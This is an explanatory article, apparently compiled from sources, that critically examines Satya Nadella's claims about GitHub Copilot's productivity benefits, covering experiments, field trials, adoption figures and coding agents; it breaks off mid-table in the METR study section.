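# Satya Nadella on GitHub Copilot and AI-assisted software development

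## What GitHub Copilot is and how Nadella first promoted it, 2021–2022

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant for writing software. It works inside the code editor, the program in which developers write and test code, and at first it only suggested the next lines as a developer typed. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where developers store and share code, sells it as a subscription. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014, has promoted Copilot since its first public preview in June 2021. He initially presented it as a way to write code faster. Later he made it the pattern for Microsoft's other AI assistants and an example of how AI makes workers in general more productive, a much broader claim that needs different evidence.

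Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 for $7.5 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Agents are Now Part of the Developer Workflow, Satya Nadella Says*. Copilot's AI model came from OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor. GitHub (2021) announced the Copilot preview on June 29, 2021, and identified the model as OpenAI Codex. GitHub said Codex was significantly better at generating code than GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, partly because Codex's training data included far more public source code.

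### How code completion works

Suppose a developer is building a web shop and needs the average of a product's customer ratings. She types a comment that describes the calculation, then the first line of a function called "average_rating". The editor sends this text and some of the surrounding code to the model, which continues it with a line that adds up the ratings and divides by how many there are. The editor displays the suggestion at the cursor, and the developer accepts, rejects or edits it, as Petri's *GitHub Copilot AI Coding Assistant Launches with a $10/Month Subscription Fee* describes. The process repeats as she continues typing.

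In the middle step, the model predicts code. It learned statistical patterns from billions of lines of public code during training, and it outputs the "most statistically likely completion" of each prompt, a phrase that Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, takes from a complaint against the companies. It does not run the code to check that it works. The line in the example is what most programmers would write, but it divides by zero and crashes when a product has no ratings yet, and the developer has to notice that. GitHub was fairly plain about this division of labour. In March 2022, GitHub's *Research* (2022) reported that developers did not much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point, and added that Copilot supplies parts which the developer must still assemble into a finished product.

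Programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced such code without the author's name and licence terms that had to accompany it. On September 16, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That law forbids removing author and licence information from a copy of an existing work, and Judge Miller, writing for the court, reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained it. The appeal did not cover the programmers' two breach-of-contract claims.

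After the developer accepts a suggestion, several steps remain before it reaches the shop's customers. She adds a check for products without ratings and saves both changes as a commit, a set of related changes saved together. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to add her commit to the team's shared code. A colleague reads it, may ask for a correction, and merges it. Customers see the average only with the next release, the next version the shop makes available to them. In 2021 and 2022, Copilot helped with the first step, writing the code. Coding agents, which prepare pull requests themselves, came later. Whether writing code faster leads to an earlier release depends on how long the other steps take.

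### Nadella's first claims

On July 27, 2021, four weeks after the preview opened, Nadella told investors on Microsoft's quarterly earnings call that professional developers using Copilot "can write code faster with less work". According to the transcript, FD Wire's *Q4 2021 Microsoft Corp Earnings Call* (2021), he credited two products to the partnership with OpenAI, Copilot and one that let non-programmers build apps by describing them in ordinary language. He gave no figure for the speed and probably had none, since GitHub says it set out to measure Copilot's effects in the months after the preview began.

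Nadella promoted Copilot in his keynote at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, in May 2022. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2022* (2022) printed much of the speech. He presented Copilot as an aid to a developer's "flow", which he described as "more than the speed at which you work". He said Copilot was suggesting more than 35 percent of newly written code in popular languages like Java and Python, and that a third of the people who had signed up for the preview used it frequently. He promised a general release that summer, free for students and verified open-source contributors. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Build 2022 Keynote* (2022) also mentions Copilot Explain, a research project that turned code into plain-language descriptions for beginners.

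Later in the same speech, Nadella said Copilot had inspired Microsoft to imagine a world where everyone, in any profession, "can have a copilot for everything they do". His only detailed example was a project with the design-software company Autodesk that would let artists change colours and move objects in its 3D program Maya by typing simple commands. Microsoft's ambition to extend the idea beyond programming was therefore public by May 2022, before GitHub had published any controlled measurement of Copilot's effect on programmers.

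Microsoft's *How AI makes developers' lives easier*, a company article from the same week, applies the 35 percent figure to the tens of thousands of developers who regularly used Copilot in the preview. These developers had volunteered for an unfinished tool and kept using it, so the share among all developers would presumably have been lower. A month later, GitHub (2022) put the share at nearly 40 percent, counting only files in which the developer had Copilot switched on, and gave the number of developers in the preview as more than 1.2 million. The user counts are hard to reconcile, since a third of 1.2 million is 400,000, well above "tens of thousands". Either "frequent" in the keynote meant something looser than "regularly" in the article, or Nadella was counting sign-ups in some other way.

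The share of code written by AI measures use, not productivity, because lines of code vary enormously in how long they take. If Copilot writes a third of a file, it might save the developer ten minutes of typing routine code, while she still spends the afternoon finding out why one of the other lines fails, or it might save her an hour of looking things up.

GitHub released Copilot to all individual developers on June 21, 2022, for $10 a month or $100 a year. On the July 26 earnings call, Nadella said that more than 400,000 people had subscribed in the first month (Microsoft, 2022). Copilot's place in his remarks had little to do with the money it was bringing in. If all of those subscribers had paid the monthly price, Copilot would have brought in about $4 million a month, or $12 million a quarter, while Microsoft had just reported quarterly revenue of $51.9 billion. The real sum was probably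 smaller, because GitHub was also offering a free trial.

Nadella now also said that Copilot "helps developers write better code faster", whereas a year earlier he had mentioned only speed. He used nearly the same words in his letter to shareholders in Microsoft's *Annual Report 2022* (2022). The evidence that GitHub published that September covered speed and satisfaction but not code quality.

### GitHub's survey and the web-server experiment

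GitHub presented that evidence, from a survey and an experiment, in *Research* (2022), a post of September 7. It surveyed more than 2,000 developers. Between 60 and 75 percent said that with Copilot they felt more fulfilled in their job, felt less frustrated when coding and could focus on more satisfying work. Some 73 percent said it helped them stay in the flow, 87 percent that it saved mental effort on repetitive tasks, and over 90 percent that it helped them finish tasks faster. The respondents were mostly professional developers and students who had used Copilot during the past year, according to VentureBeat's *Study provides insights on GitHub Copilot’s impact on developer productivity*. The survey therefore recorded users' impressions, had no comparison group, and probably included few people who had tried Copilot and dropped it.

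The experiment was stronger. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes it in full. One of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research, two at GitHub and one at MIT. They recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork between May 15 and June 20, 2022, the day before Copilot's general release. They randomly assigned 45 to a group with Copilot and 50 to a group without it. The programmers had six years of coding experience on average, and most were between 25 and 34 and lived in India or Pakistan.

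Every participant had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server is the program that answers when a browser asks for a web page. This one received requests and produced replies as text, so it did not need a network connection. It had to return the contents of the requested file if it existed, a 404 error if it did not, and other error codes for malformed requests or unsupported request types. Participants started with skeleton code and a written description. They could see twelve automated tests but could not change them. Each participant's time ran from the creation of their copy of the project to the first commit that passed all twelve tests.

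The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video. The other group could use anything except Copilot, including web search and the programmers' question site Stack Overflow. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71.17 minutes on average and those without it 160.89 minutes. The reduction in time is the difference divided by the longer time:

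(160.89 − 71.17) / 160.89 = 0.558, or 55.8 percent.

The change in speed is a different figure because speed, measured in tasks per hour, is the inverse of time. If the time falls by a fraction r, speed is multiplied by 1 / (1 − r). With r = 0.558, that is 1 / 0.442, or about 2.26, which matches 160.89 divided by 71.17. The Copilot group therefore worked at roughly 2.3 times the speed of the other group.

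Peng and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 89 percent for the reduction, which is the range of true effects that the data reasonably allow. By the same formula, that means working from about 1.3 to about 9 times as fast. A gap this large would arise by luck about twice in a thousand such trials, so the experiment gives good grounds for thinking that Copilot helped with this task, but only a rough idea of how much. Four people, all working without Copilot, took longer than 300 minutes, but Peng and colleagues say that the result holds when those four are left out.

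Some of the secondary findings are weaker than they look. GitHub's post listed a higher completion rate with Copilot, 78 percent against 70, as a separate finding, but the paper says the difference is not statistically significant. The paper also reports that less experienced programmers gained more, and presents this as a reason to hope that such tools could help people move into software careers. The estimate for experience just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063), and the sample was small even before it was divided by age, income and education.

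The exit survey may be the most useful part of the study for judging Nadella's later claims. After an hour with Copilot, the group that used it estimated, on average, that it had raised their productivity by 35 percent. The other group watched a one-minute demonstration and gave the same average estimate of how much it would have helped them. Both estimates were well off the measured figure, which is a reason to be careful with any survey in which developers rate their own speed, including the one GitHub published alongside the experiment.

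### What one exercise can show, and the slogan "55% faster"

Because access to Copilot was assigned at random, the experiment can show that it made programmers like these faster at this exercise. The survey and the usage figures cannot establish cause. The average times cover only those who finished, and ten people dropped out of one group and fifteen out of the other, which slightly weakens the randomization. The participants also knew which group they were in. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap of an hour and a half.

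Generalizing from this result is harder, because the task probably suited Copilot unusually well. A small web server is among the most common programming exercises, and the public code that the model was trained on must have contained many of them. Participants also started nearly from scratch, with a complete description and ready-made tests, whereas professional developers mostly change large bodies of code that other people wrote, often to meet requirements that nobody has fully spelled out. Peng and colleagues say that they did not study collaboration on large projects or examine code quality, which Copilot might improve by suggesting something better than the programmer would have written, or worsen if the programmer pays less attention.

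The time Copilot saves also depends on how much of a developer's job is writing code. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends 30 percent of her week writing code and Copilot cuts that time by the full 55.8 percent. Her week's work then takes about 17 percent less time, so she works at 1.2 times her old speed, compared with 2.3 times in the experiment. The team gains less if colleagues spend longer reviewing the extra code.

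The companies that sold the product chose the task, ran the trial and announced the result. A seller has some reason to pick a task that suits its tool, and more reason to publicize a good result than a poor one. This does not make the number wrong. The paper includes the job advertisement, the pay scale and the instructions, which is more than most vendors publish, so anyone could repeat the trial.

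The slogan took shape in GitHub's post, which said that developers with Copilot finished "55% faster". Taken literally, the phrase understates the measured effect. Someone who works 55 percent faster needs 1 / 1.55 of the time, which here would be 104 minutes rather than the measured 71. The paper makes the same mistake in a conditional extrapolation to the 4.6 million Americans in computer and mathematical occupations, where it treats 55.8 percent less time as a 55.8 percent increase in productivity.

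*Sea Change in Software Development* (June 2023) repeated the number from GitHub's post, described the JavaScript exercise, and offered the result as a foundation for further evidence of Copilot's "large and growing benefit". The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) says that the early evidence on productivity relies heavily on this one number, and points out that GitHub's own researchers produced it by studying 95 developers building one small server.

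The same review offers some support for the original finding. The consulting firm McKinsey ran a laboratory study with more than forty of its developers and found similar time savings, so the effect was probably real and large for short, well-defined tasks. Each later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than GitHub had, and the largest field experiment, in which developers did their ordinary work at three organizations, found roughly half GitHub's figure.

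## Copilot as the model for Microsoft's other assistants, 2023–2024

In March 2023, Microsoft introduced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. It included Business Chat, which answers questions from a company's own e-mails, documents, meetings and calendars. The trade site SightsIn Plus quoted Nadella calling the product "our new copilot for work". The same article supported the promise of higher productivity "for everyone" with GitHub figures that reflected only programmers' impressions, such as the 88 percent of GitHub Copilot users who said they were more productive.

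Over the next year and a half, Nadella built a general argument on GitHub Copilot, mostly in answers to analysts on Microsoft's earnings calls. He never set it out in full, but its steps were that Copilot makes developers more productive, that developers are knowledge workers, and that an assistant built on the same pattern should therefore also bring gains in office work, sales, customer service and security. The conclusion depends on how large the gain for developers was, and on whether other office work resembles programming in the ways that make Copilot useful.

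### From "no brainer" to spell check

On July 25, 2023, an analyst asked Nadella how quickly customers could start using generative AI. He replied that the easiest way was to adopt a finished product, and that GitHub Copilot was "sort of the no brainer" for making all the software developers in any organisation more productive, whether a bank, a retailer or a software company (Microsoft, 2023).

Later on the call, Mark Murphy of JP Morgan credited GitHub Copilot with raising developers' productivity by 40 to 50 percent or more, and asked whether Microsoft's assistants for office work, security and sales would bring similar gains. Nadella replied, "the opportunity we see". He said there was "good empirical evidence" for GitHub Copilot, and that Microsoft was still working on evidence for the other copilots and would have it over the course of the year. Microsoft 365 Copilot was then going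 out to 600 paying customers in an early-access programme, so he was forecasting its benefits largely from GitHub Copilot's results.

In October, Nadella told investors that GitHub Copilot was increasing developer productivity "by up to 55%" (Microsoft, 2023). That number was the average result of the web-server experiment, but "up to" makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since any smaller gain is also consistent with it.

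Nadella made this argument most fully on January 30, 2024, when an analyst from Citi asked about Copilot's price. He said that software development was where the new AI was "most evolved in terms of its economic benefits or productivity benefits", and that Copilot was becoming standard equipment for developers. He compared it to spell check, saying "if you take away spellcheck from Word, I'll be unemployable". The comparison works fairly well for code completion, which also runs in the background and leaves the decision to the writer. But it is about dependence, and people can depend on a tool that hasn't saved them much time.

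In the transcript from Microsoft (2024), Nadella suggested that customers would shift two or three percent of their operating expenses into software that made their staff more productive. For a developer who costs her employer $150,000 a year, that would be $3,000 to $4,500, while an individual Copilot subscription cost $100 a year. Nadella said he had never thought of programming tools as a business that could take a share of what companies spend on development. He applied the same reasoning, which depends on accurate estimates of productivity, to the sales, service and security copilots and to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

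In April 2024, Nadella added that companies would have to simplify and automate their processes, and that this "culture change" would limit how fast the benefits arrived and create differences between firms. This is plausible, but it makes his argument harder to test, because a company that sees no benefit may have changed too little.

### What the adoption figures count

Nadella regularly supported his case with figures on how many customers had bought GitHub Copilot. The unit changed from call to call.

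| Earnings call | Figure for GitHub Copilot | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | More than 27,000 organisations on the business plan | Developers per organisation; individual subscribers |
| October 2023 | Over 1 million paid users; more than 37,000 organisations | How often they used it |
| January 2024 | Over 1.3 million paid subscribers; more than 50,000 organisations | How many subscribers belonged to organisations |
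| April 2024 | 1.8 million paid subscribers | Organisations; how often subscribers used it |
| July 2024 | More than 77,000 organisations; over 40 percent of GitHub's revenue growth | Subscribers; Copilot's revenue in dollars |
| October 2024 | 55 percent more customers for the Enterprise plan than a quarter earlier | The number of customers before or after |

The number of organisations using Copilot nearly tripled in the year to July 2024, but it is much less clear how deeply they had adopted it. Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CIO Dive in July 2023 that one would need to know how many people the 27,000 organisations covered and which price tier they were on. The January 2024 figures give a rough upper limit of 26 subscribers per organisation on average, if all 1.3 million subscribers had belonged to the 50,000 organisations. The true average was lower because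 many subscribers were individuals.

Microsoft (2024) reported in July that Copilot accounted for over 40 percent of GitHub's revenue growth, rather than of its total revenue, which was running at $2 billion a year. In April, Nadella had put GitHub's revenue growth at over 45 percent (Microsoft, 2024). If revenue had grown by 45 percent to reach $2 billion, the increase would have been about $620 million, and Copilot's share roughly $250 million. Microsoft's revenue that year was more than $245 billion, so Copilot had added roughly 0.1 percent to it. Nadella also said that Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it.

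By October 2024, Nadella was using GitHub Copilot as a benchmark for other products. He said that DAX Copilot, which drafts doctors' notes from their conversations with patients, was growing its revenue faster than GitHub Copilot had in its first year (Microsoft, 2024). The comparison shows investors that this kind of assistant sells, but it doesn't measure whether the assistants make people more productive. For developers, the best evidence on productivity from these years comes from three field experiments.

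### The experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed randomized trials that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own developers in 2022 and 2023. The companies designed the trials to decide whether and how widely to adopt Copilot, and the researchers registered the study only after the trials. Two of the six authors, Sonia Jaffe and Sida Peng, worked at Microsoft. Peng and Mert Demirer of MIT had also worked on the web-server experiment.

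Microsoft began its trial in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States, and offered Copilot by e-mail to a randomly chosen half. Accenture began in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. It gave 61 percent of them access, offered them training, and asked managers to encourage them. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 developers in the autumn of 2023, but randomly chose which teams to invite up to six weeks before others.

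The researchers excluded some people, including those who had changed jobs or started early, which left 4,867 developers. They measured completed tasks by counting each developer's pull requests per week, then combined the three results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each result's weight is proportional to one divided by the square of its standard error, which is how far an estimate would typically differ from the true value by chance. The last column of the table is calculated from that formula.

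| Company | Developers analysed | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error (points) | Weight in combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26.08% | 10.3 | 100% |

The 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

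26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3 = 26.08 ± 20.2, or about 6 to 46 percent.

Copilot probably helped these developers, but the data fit a modest gain about as well as a very large one. The total of 4,867 developers makes the result sound firmer than it is. The manufacturer supplied 62 percent of the developers but only 6 percent of the weight, because the difference in access there lasted just a few weeks. Nearly two thirds of the weight comes from Microsoft's own employees, and only the Microsoft result is statistically significant by itself. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, the journal version, adds in its abstract that results vary across the experiments.

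The gap between the 26 percent and GitHub's "55%" is also larger than it looks. Measured as output, the web-server exercise showed a gain of about 126 percent, roughly five times the gain in ordinary work. Cui and colleagues find this unsurprising, since Copilot may suit some coding tasks less well and coding is only part of a developer's job.

Their estimate applies to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Only 8.5 percent of the invited group at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent. In April, Microsoft ended the trial early because developers in the other group were asking for access. To find the effect on users, the researchers essentially divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in adoption. If an offer raises a group's output by 5 percent and half the group accepts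 it, the gain per user is 10 percent, provided the offer does nothing for those who decline.

The effect of offering Copilot may be more relevant to a manager deciding whether to buy it for everyone. At Microsoft and Accenture, before the other group gained access, the offer raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7 percent, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. Cui and colleagues caution that adoption rose considerably later. Even so, around 30 to 40 percent of developers across the three companies never tried the tool, although trying it took almost no effort. That is hard to reconcile with calling it a "no brainer" for every developer in every organisation, and it is a reason not to equate paid seats with use.

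Developers can open more pull requests without producing more useful software. *Vibe Coding* lists confusing output volume with productivity as a recurring reason that studies of AI coding tools seem to disagree. Cui and colleagues could not examine the code, so they relied on indirect signs of quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10 percent, which is encouraging. At Accenture, developers compiled their code 92 percent more often, but the success rate fell by 17 percent. Developers may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to test them.

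Accenture had also started another trial, which it abandoned after a layoff affected 42 percent of the participants. That trial's estimate was minus 39 percent, but with a standard error of 37 points it is very imprecise. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21 percent. In January 2024, a month after Accenture's main trial ended, Nadella announced that the firm would roll out Copilot to 50,000 developers that year.

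In Microsoft's data, developers with less than the median tenure, which was somewhere between two and four years, completed 39 percent more pull requests with Copilot, while those with longer tenure completed 13 percent more. By job level, the gains were 40 percent for junior developers and 7 percent for senior ones. Commits and builds show the same pattern, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Newer employees were also more likely to adopt Copilot, at 82 percent against 72, and to keep using it. Demirer put the finding more strongly in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, telling MIT Sloan's Walsh that for more experienced developers "we actually don't see much of an effect". The experiments give reason to suspect this but do not establish it.

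### The step from code to office work

A real gain for developers may not carry over to other jobs. Nadella touched on a main difficulty in April 2024, when an analyst asked whether poor data was holding companies back. He described GitHub Copilot as "an entire system" and not just a model. The system includes an interpreter, which runs the code, and a debugger, which helps find out why it fails. He said Microsoft was now creating "GitHub Copilot-like scenarios for every business system", but most office documents have no interpreter or debugger.

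When the web shop's rating function crashes on a product without ratings, the error message shows the developer the faulty line, and she can repeat the test after every change with little effort. Suppose that Microsoft 365 Copilot summarizes an hour-long meeting for a sales manager who missed it, and omits a customer's request for a later delivery date. The summary reads well. The manager can find the omission by reading the transcript, which uses up the time the summary saved, or by hearing from an annoyed customer. Nadella had said in January that summarizing was the most common use of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

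The contrast has limits. Tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for, and some office work has its own checks. For example, an invoice has to match an order, and a customer whose problem remains unsolved will call again. Small flaws also do less harm in many documents, such as e-mails, than in code, where one wrong character can stop a program. The argument from GitHub Copilot is therefore stronger for invoices and customer service than for meeting summaries or strategy papers.

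Part of Microsoft's answer was to supply the model with a company's own records, a technique called grounding. In an example Nadella described in July 2024, a salesperson receives an e-mail from a customer about an order. The software retrieves the order from the sales database and adds it and the e-mail to the prompt, and the model drafts a reply. Grounding gives the model facts that it would otherwise lack or invent, and gives the salesperson a record to compare with the draft, but it does not ensure that the reply is good.

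The lack of a test also makes the benefit harder to measure. Demirer told Walsh that software development was a very good place to study the value of AI because most of a developer's output leaves a clear record, whereas the output of managers and salespeople is "a lot harder to pin down". GitHub Copilot may have had the best evidence of benefit partly because such evidence was easiest to collect in programming.

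Nadella did provide some of the evidence he had promised for the other copilots. In January 2024, he said early users of Microsoft 365 Copilot were 29 percent faster at tasks such as searching, writing and summarizing. In October, he reported that employees in a trial at Vodafone had saved an average of three hours a week, and that Vodafone would extend the product to 68,000 people. Three hours is 7.5 percent of a 40-hour week. He did not say how the speed gain or the time saved was measured, and the 29 percent figure, which covers selected tasks, is subject to the same doubts as GitHub's result on one exercise.

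Research on other AI tools gives his argument some independent support, because it found gains among people who do not write code. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 14 percent, and an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group improved by 12 to 25 percent on 18 tasks designed to resemble their work. These gains are well below the 40 to 50 percent Murphy had asked about.

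Murphy returned to the subject in July 2024 and asked whether copilots could replicate developers' productivity gains among knowledge workers in general. Nadella answered by describing the design of Copilot Workspace, a new GitHub tool. A developer starts with a description of a problem, and the system drafts a specification and a plan before changing files across the whole project. He said Microsoft was copying this design into Microsoft 365 Copilot and would do the same for marketing, finance, sales and customer service. Copying the design does not guarantee the same gains, which depend on the work. The web-server exercise and the three company trials had also tested code completion, while Workspace was meant to plan and carry out much more of the task itself.

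## Agents and the claim that AI writes 30% of Microsoft's code, 2025

At Meta's LlamaCon conference on April 29, 2025, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg asked Nadella how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing. Nadella replied, "I'd say maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos", and added that some projects were probably all written by software (Crouse, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Nadella*). Repos, or repositories, are the shared stores where teams keep their code.

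Nadella gave that rough estimate on stage, and reporters differed on its wording. GeekWire and Crouse quote him as saying "and some of our projects". The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code* has "in some of our projects", which would limit the whole figure to certain projects. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft’s code* (2025), gives only the top of the range.

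Nadella also said results were mixed, with AI making more progress in Python than in C++. Analytics Vidhya's *5 Insights by Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg* also lists C# among the languages where he reported good results. Much of Windows is in C and C++, so a company-wide average could hide big differences between teams. Zuckerberg had no comparable number for Meta, but expected AI to do perhaps half of its development within the next year.

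### What counts as code written by AI

Microsoft did not explain how it arrived at the figure. Nadella probably meant new code, though his words taken literally describe all the code in Microsoft's repositories, including decades of work that predates these tools. Even for new code, the share depends on when and how one counts.

Suppose the developer at the web shop accepts 40 lines from Copilot and types 70 herself. Before committing, she deletes 10 of Copilot's lines and rewrites another 15 of them, and her colleague merges the remaining 100 lines. If lines are counted when she accepts them, AI wrote 40 of 110, or 36 percent. In the merged code, the share is 30 percent if the rewritten lines still count as Copilot's and 15 percent if they don't. If Copilot then adds 100 lines of routine tests, the share rises from 30 percent to 65 percent, although the rest of her work took as long as before.

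The difference between Nadella's figure and GitHub's 2022 figure of nearly 40 percent does not establish a decline. GitHub's figure covered only files with Copilot switched on, while Nadella's presumably included developers who rarely or never used it.

### A large share and a small gain

The best independent check on the figure is a study of public code by Simone Daniotti and three co-authors, published in *Science* in 2026. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (functions are self-contained blocks of code, such as the web shop's "average_rating"). They applied it to more than 30 million commits that about 160,000 developers in six countries made to open-source Python projects between 2019 and 2024.

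The examples of human code were mainly functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a different model wrote a new function from the description. This produced pairs of human-written and AI-written functions that did roughly the same job. When the classifier is given one unseen function of each kind, it scores the AI-written one higher about 96 percent of the time.

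By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29 percent of new Python functions by US developers. The share was 23 to 24 percent in Germany and France, 20 percent in India, 15 percent in Russia and 12 percent in China, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. Daniotti's team considers the US figure remarkably similar to Microsoft's, which it takes as a sign that its results hold outside open-source code. I am wary of relying on this match, since nobody outside Microsoft knows what Nadella's number includes, but his range is at least plausible.

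The researchers compared each US developer's commits with the same person's commits in other quarters, adjusting for trends that affected everyone, to estimate the effect on output. An increase from no AI use to 29 percent was associated with 3.6 percent more commits.

That is small by a rough calculation. If developers had written as much as before and AI had only added to it, a 29 percent share would have meant an increase of 1 / (1 − 0.29) − 1, or about 41 percent. If the amount of code instead grew by 3.6 percent, in line with commits, there would now be 103.6 functions for every 100 before, with AI writing 30 and people writing 73.6. On these assumptions, about 26 of the 30 AI-written functions replaced code that people would otherwise have written, and fewer than four were additional.

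A large share of AI-written code can therefore go with a small gain in output. Developers may still have saved a lot of time. Many people write open-source code alongside a job, and someone who finishes a contribution an hour early may spend that hour at work or with her family, where GitHub records nothing. Errors in measuring each person's AI use also lower the estimate, as Daniotti and colleagues point out. When they averaged the larger effects from laboratory and field experiments and scaled them to a 29 percent share, they got gains of 6.0 to 15.7 percent.

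The estimate is also not very stable. In an earlier draft, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated the increase at 2.4 percent for nearly the same share, and cautioned that their method was not designed to establish cause. Neither version measures code quality.

In the *Science* article, the whole gain came from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2 percent. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced, but early-career developers showed no significant gain. In the trials at Microsoft, by contrast, junior developers seemed to benefit more, though the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that experienced developers spot the AI's mistakes faster. That skill matters more when the AI writes whole changes instead of single lines.

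### From completing lines to doing tasks

The day after LlamaCon, Nadella told investors that Microsoft was turning GitHub Copilot "from pair to peer programmer" (Microsoft, 2025). In pair programming, two developers work on the same code, whereas a peer does a task alone and returns with the result.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) classes chat assistants as the generation after code completion. They answer questions and write longer pieces of code on request. A coding agent starts from a task and works in a loop. When the web shop's rating function crashes on a product without ratings, the developer describes the bug in an issue, GitHub's form for reporting problems and requesting features, and assigns it to Copilot. The agent searches the project for the function, adds a check for zero ratings, writes a test and runs it. If the test fails, the software feeds the error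 message back to the model, which tries another edit. This continues until the tests pass or the agent reaches another stopping point.

Nadella presented the full coding agent at Build in May. In the speech, printed in CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025*, he said developers could assign it bug fixes, new features and maintenance, and "it will complete these tasks autonomously". The agent sets up a virtual machine to work in and a branch, which is a separate line of work that leaves the main code untouched. It finishes with a draft pull request, so a person still decides whether to accept the change and remains accountable for the code the agent wrote.

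At GitHub's Universe conference in October, Nadella introduced agents by recalling earlier changes in developers' tools, beginning with the move from assembly language to compilers. Assembly language spells out a processor's individual instructions, while compilers translate more readable code into them. The comparison makes agents sound a little more reliable than they are. Compilers follow fixed rules and developers seldom need to check their output, whereas an agent can misunderstand the issue and still produce code that runs.

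At Universe, GitHub announced Agent HQ, a plan to let developers run agents from several companies in one place. In Dwarkesh Patel's November interview *Satya Nadella*, Nadella called it "the cable TV of all these AI agents". The developer would assign tasks from a screen called Mission Control, watch the agents work on separate branches, and then "quickly steer and triage" what they produced. Nadella also wanted a record of which agent had changed which code, and when. Such a record helps to establish what went wrong after a failure, but it doesn't give the developer more time to read the code beforehand, and an agent can produce a change much faster than a person can carefully check it.

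### More users, a smaller share of the market

On the April call, Nadella said that GitHub Copilot had over 15 million users, more than four times as many as a year earlier. He did not separate free from paid accounts, but the number must include many free ones. His figures imply between three and four million users in April 2024, when he had reported only 1.8 million paid subscribers. GitHub had also opened a free plan to everyone in December 2024, so user growth is a poor measure of growth in paying customers.

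In November, he told Patel that Copilot had gone from 20 to 26 million "subs" in the latest quarter. Even at $100 a year, the price of the cheapest individual plan, 26 million paid subscriptions would have brought in $2.6 billion a year. The revenue estimate discussed in that conversation was about $1 billion, so most of the 26 million were probably not paying.

The estimate came from the other interviewer, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis. He put Copilot's revenue at about $500 million a year at the end of 2024, when it had almost no competition. A year later its revenue had doubled, but many rivals had emerged and the whole market was worth $5 billion to $6 billion. Anthropic's Claude Code and the AI code editor Cursor each earned about as much as Copilot, and OpenAI's Codex was close behind. Copilot's share had fallen from well over half to less than a quarter. Patel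 asked why anyone should be confident that Microsoft would keep winning.

Nadella did not dispute the figures. "There's no birthright here", he said, and Microsoft would "get toppled" if it failed to innovate. He was still optimistic, arguing that a smaller share of a much bigger market can be worth more, as Microsoft had found when it moved from selling server software, where its share was high, to cloud computing, where it is lower. Copilot's revenue has doubled, which supports this argument so far. He also argued that Microsoft benefits whichever agent wins, because developers use GitHub to store the code that agents write.

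He also said that 80 percent of new GitHub members use Copilot in some way, partly because its code-review agent is on by default. This helps Microsoft's business, but people who use Copilot because of a default setting have not necessarily chosen it or become more productive with it.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

The most discussed productivity experiment of 2025 mainly tested Cursor with Anthropic's models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran it between February and June, and *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. They had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects were mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

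Each developer listed real bugs, features and other work that the project needed, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Defining the tasks first avoids a weakness of experiments that count pull requests, as Cui and colleagues did, because developers with AI might split the same work into more pieces. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, often using Cursor's chat or agent functions. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, including Copilot's code completion.

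They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The table gives the results in minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on time | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
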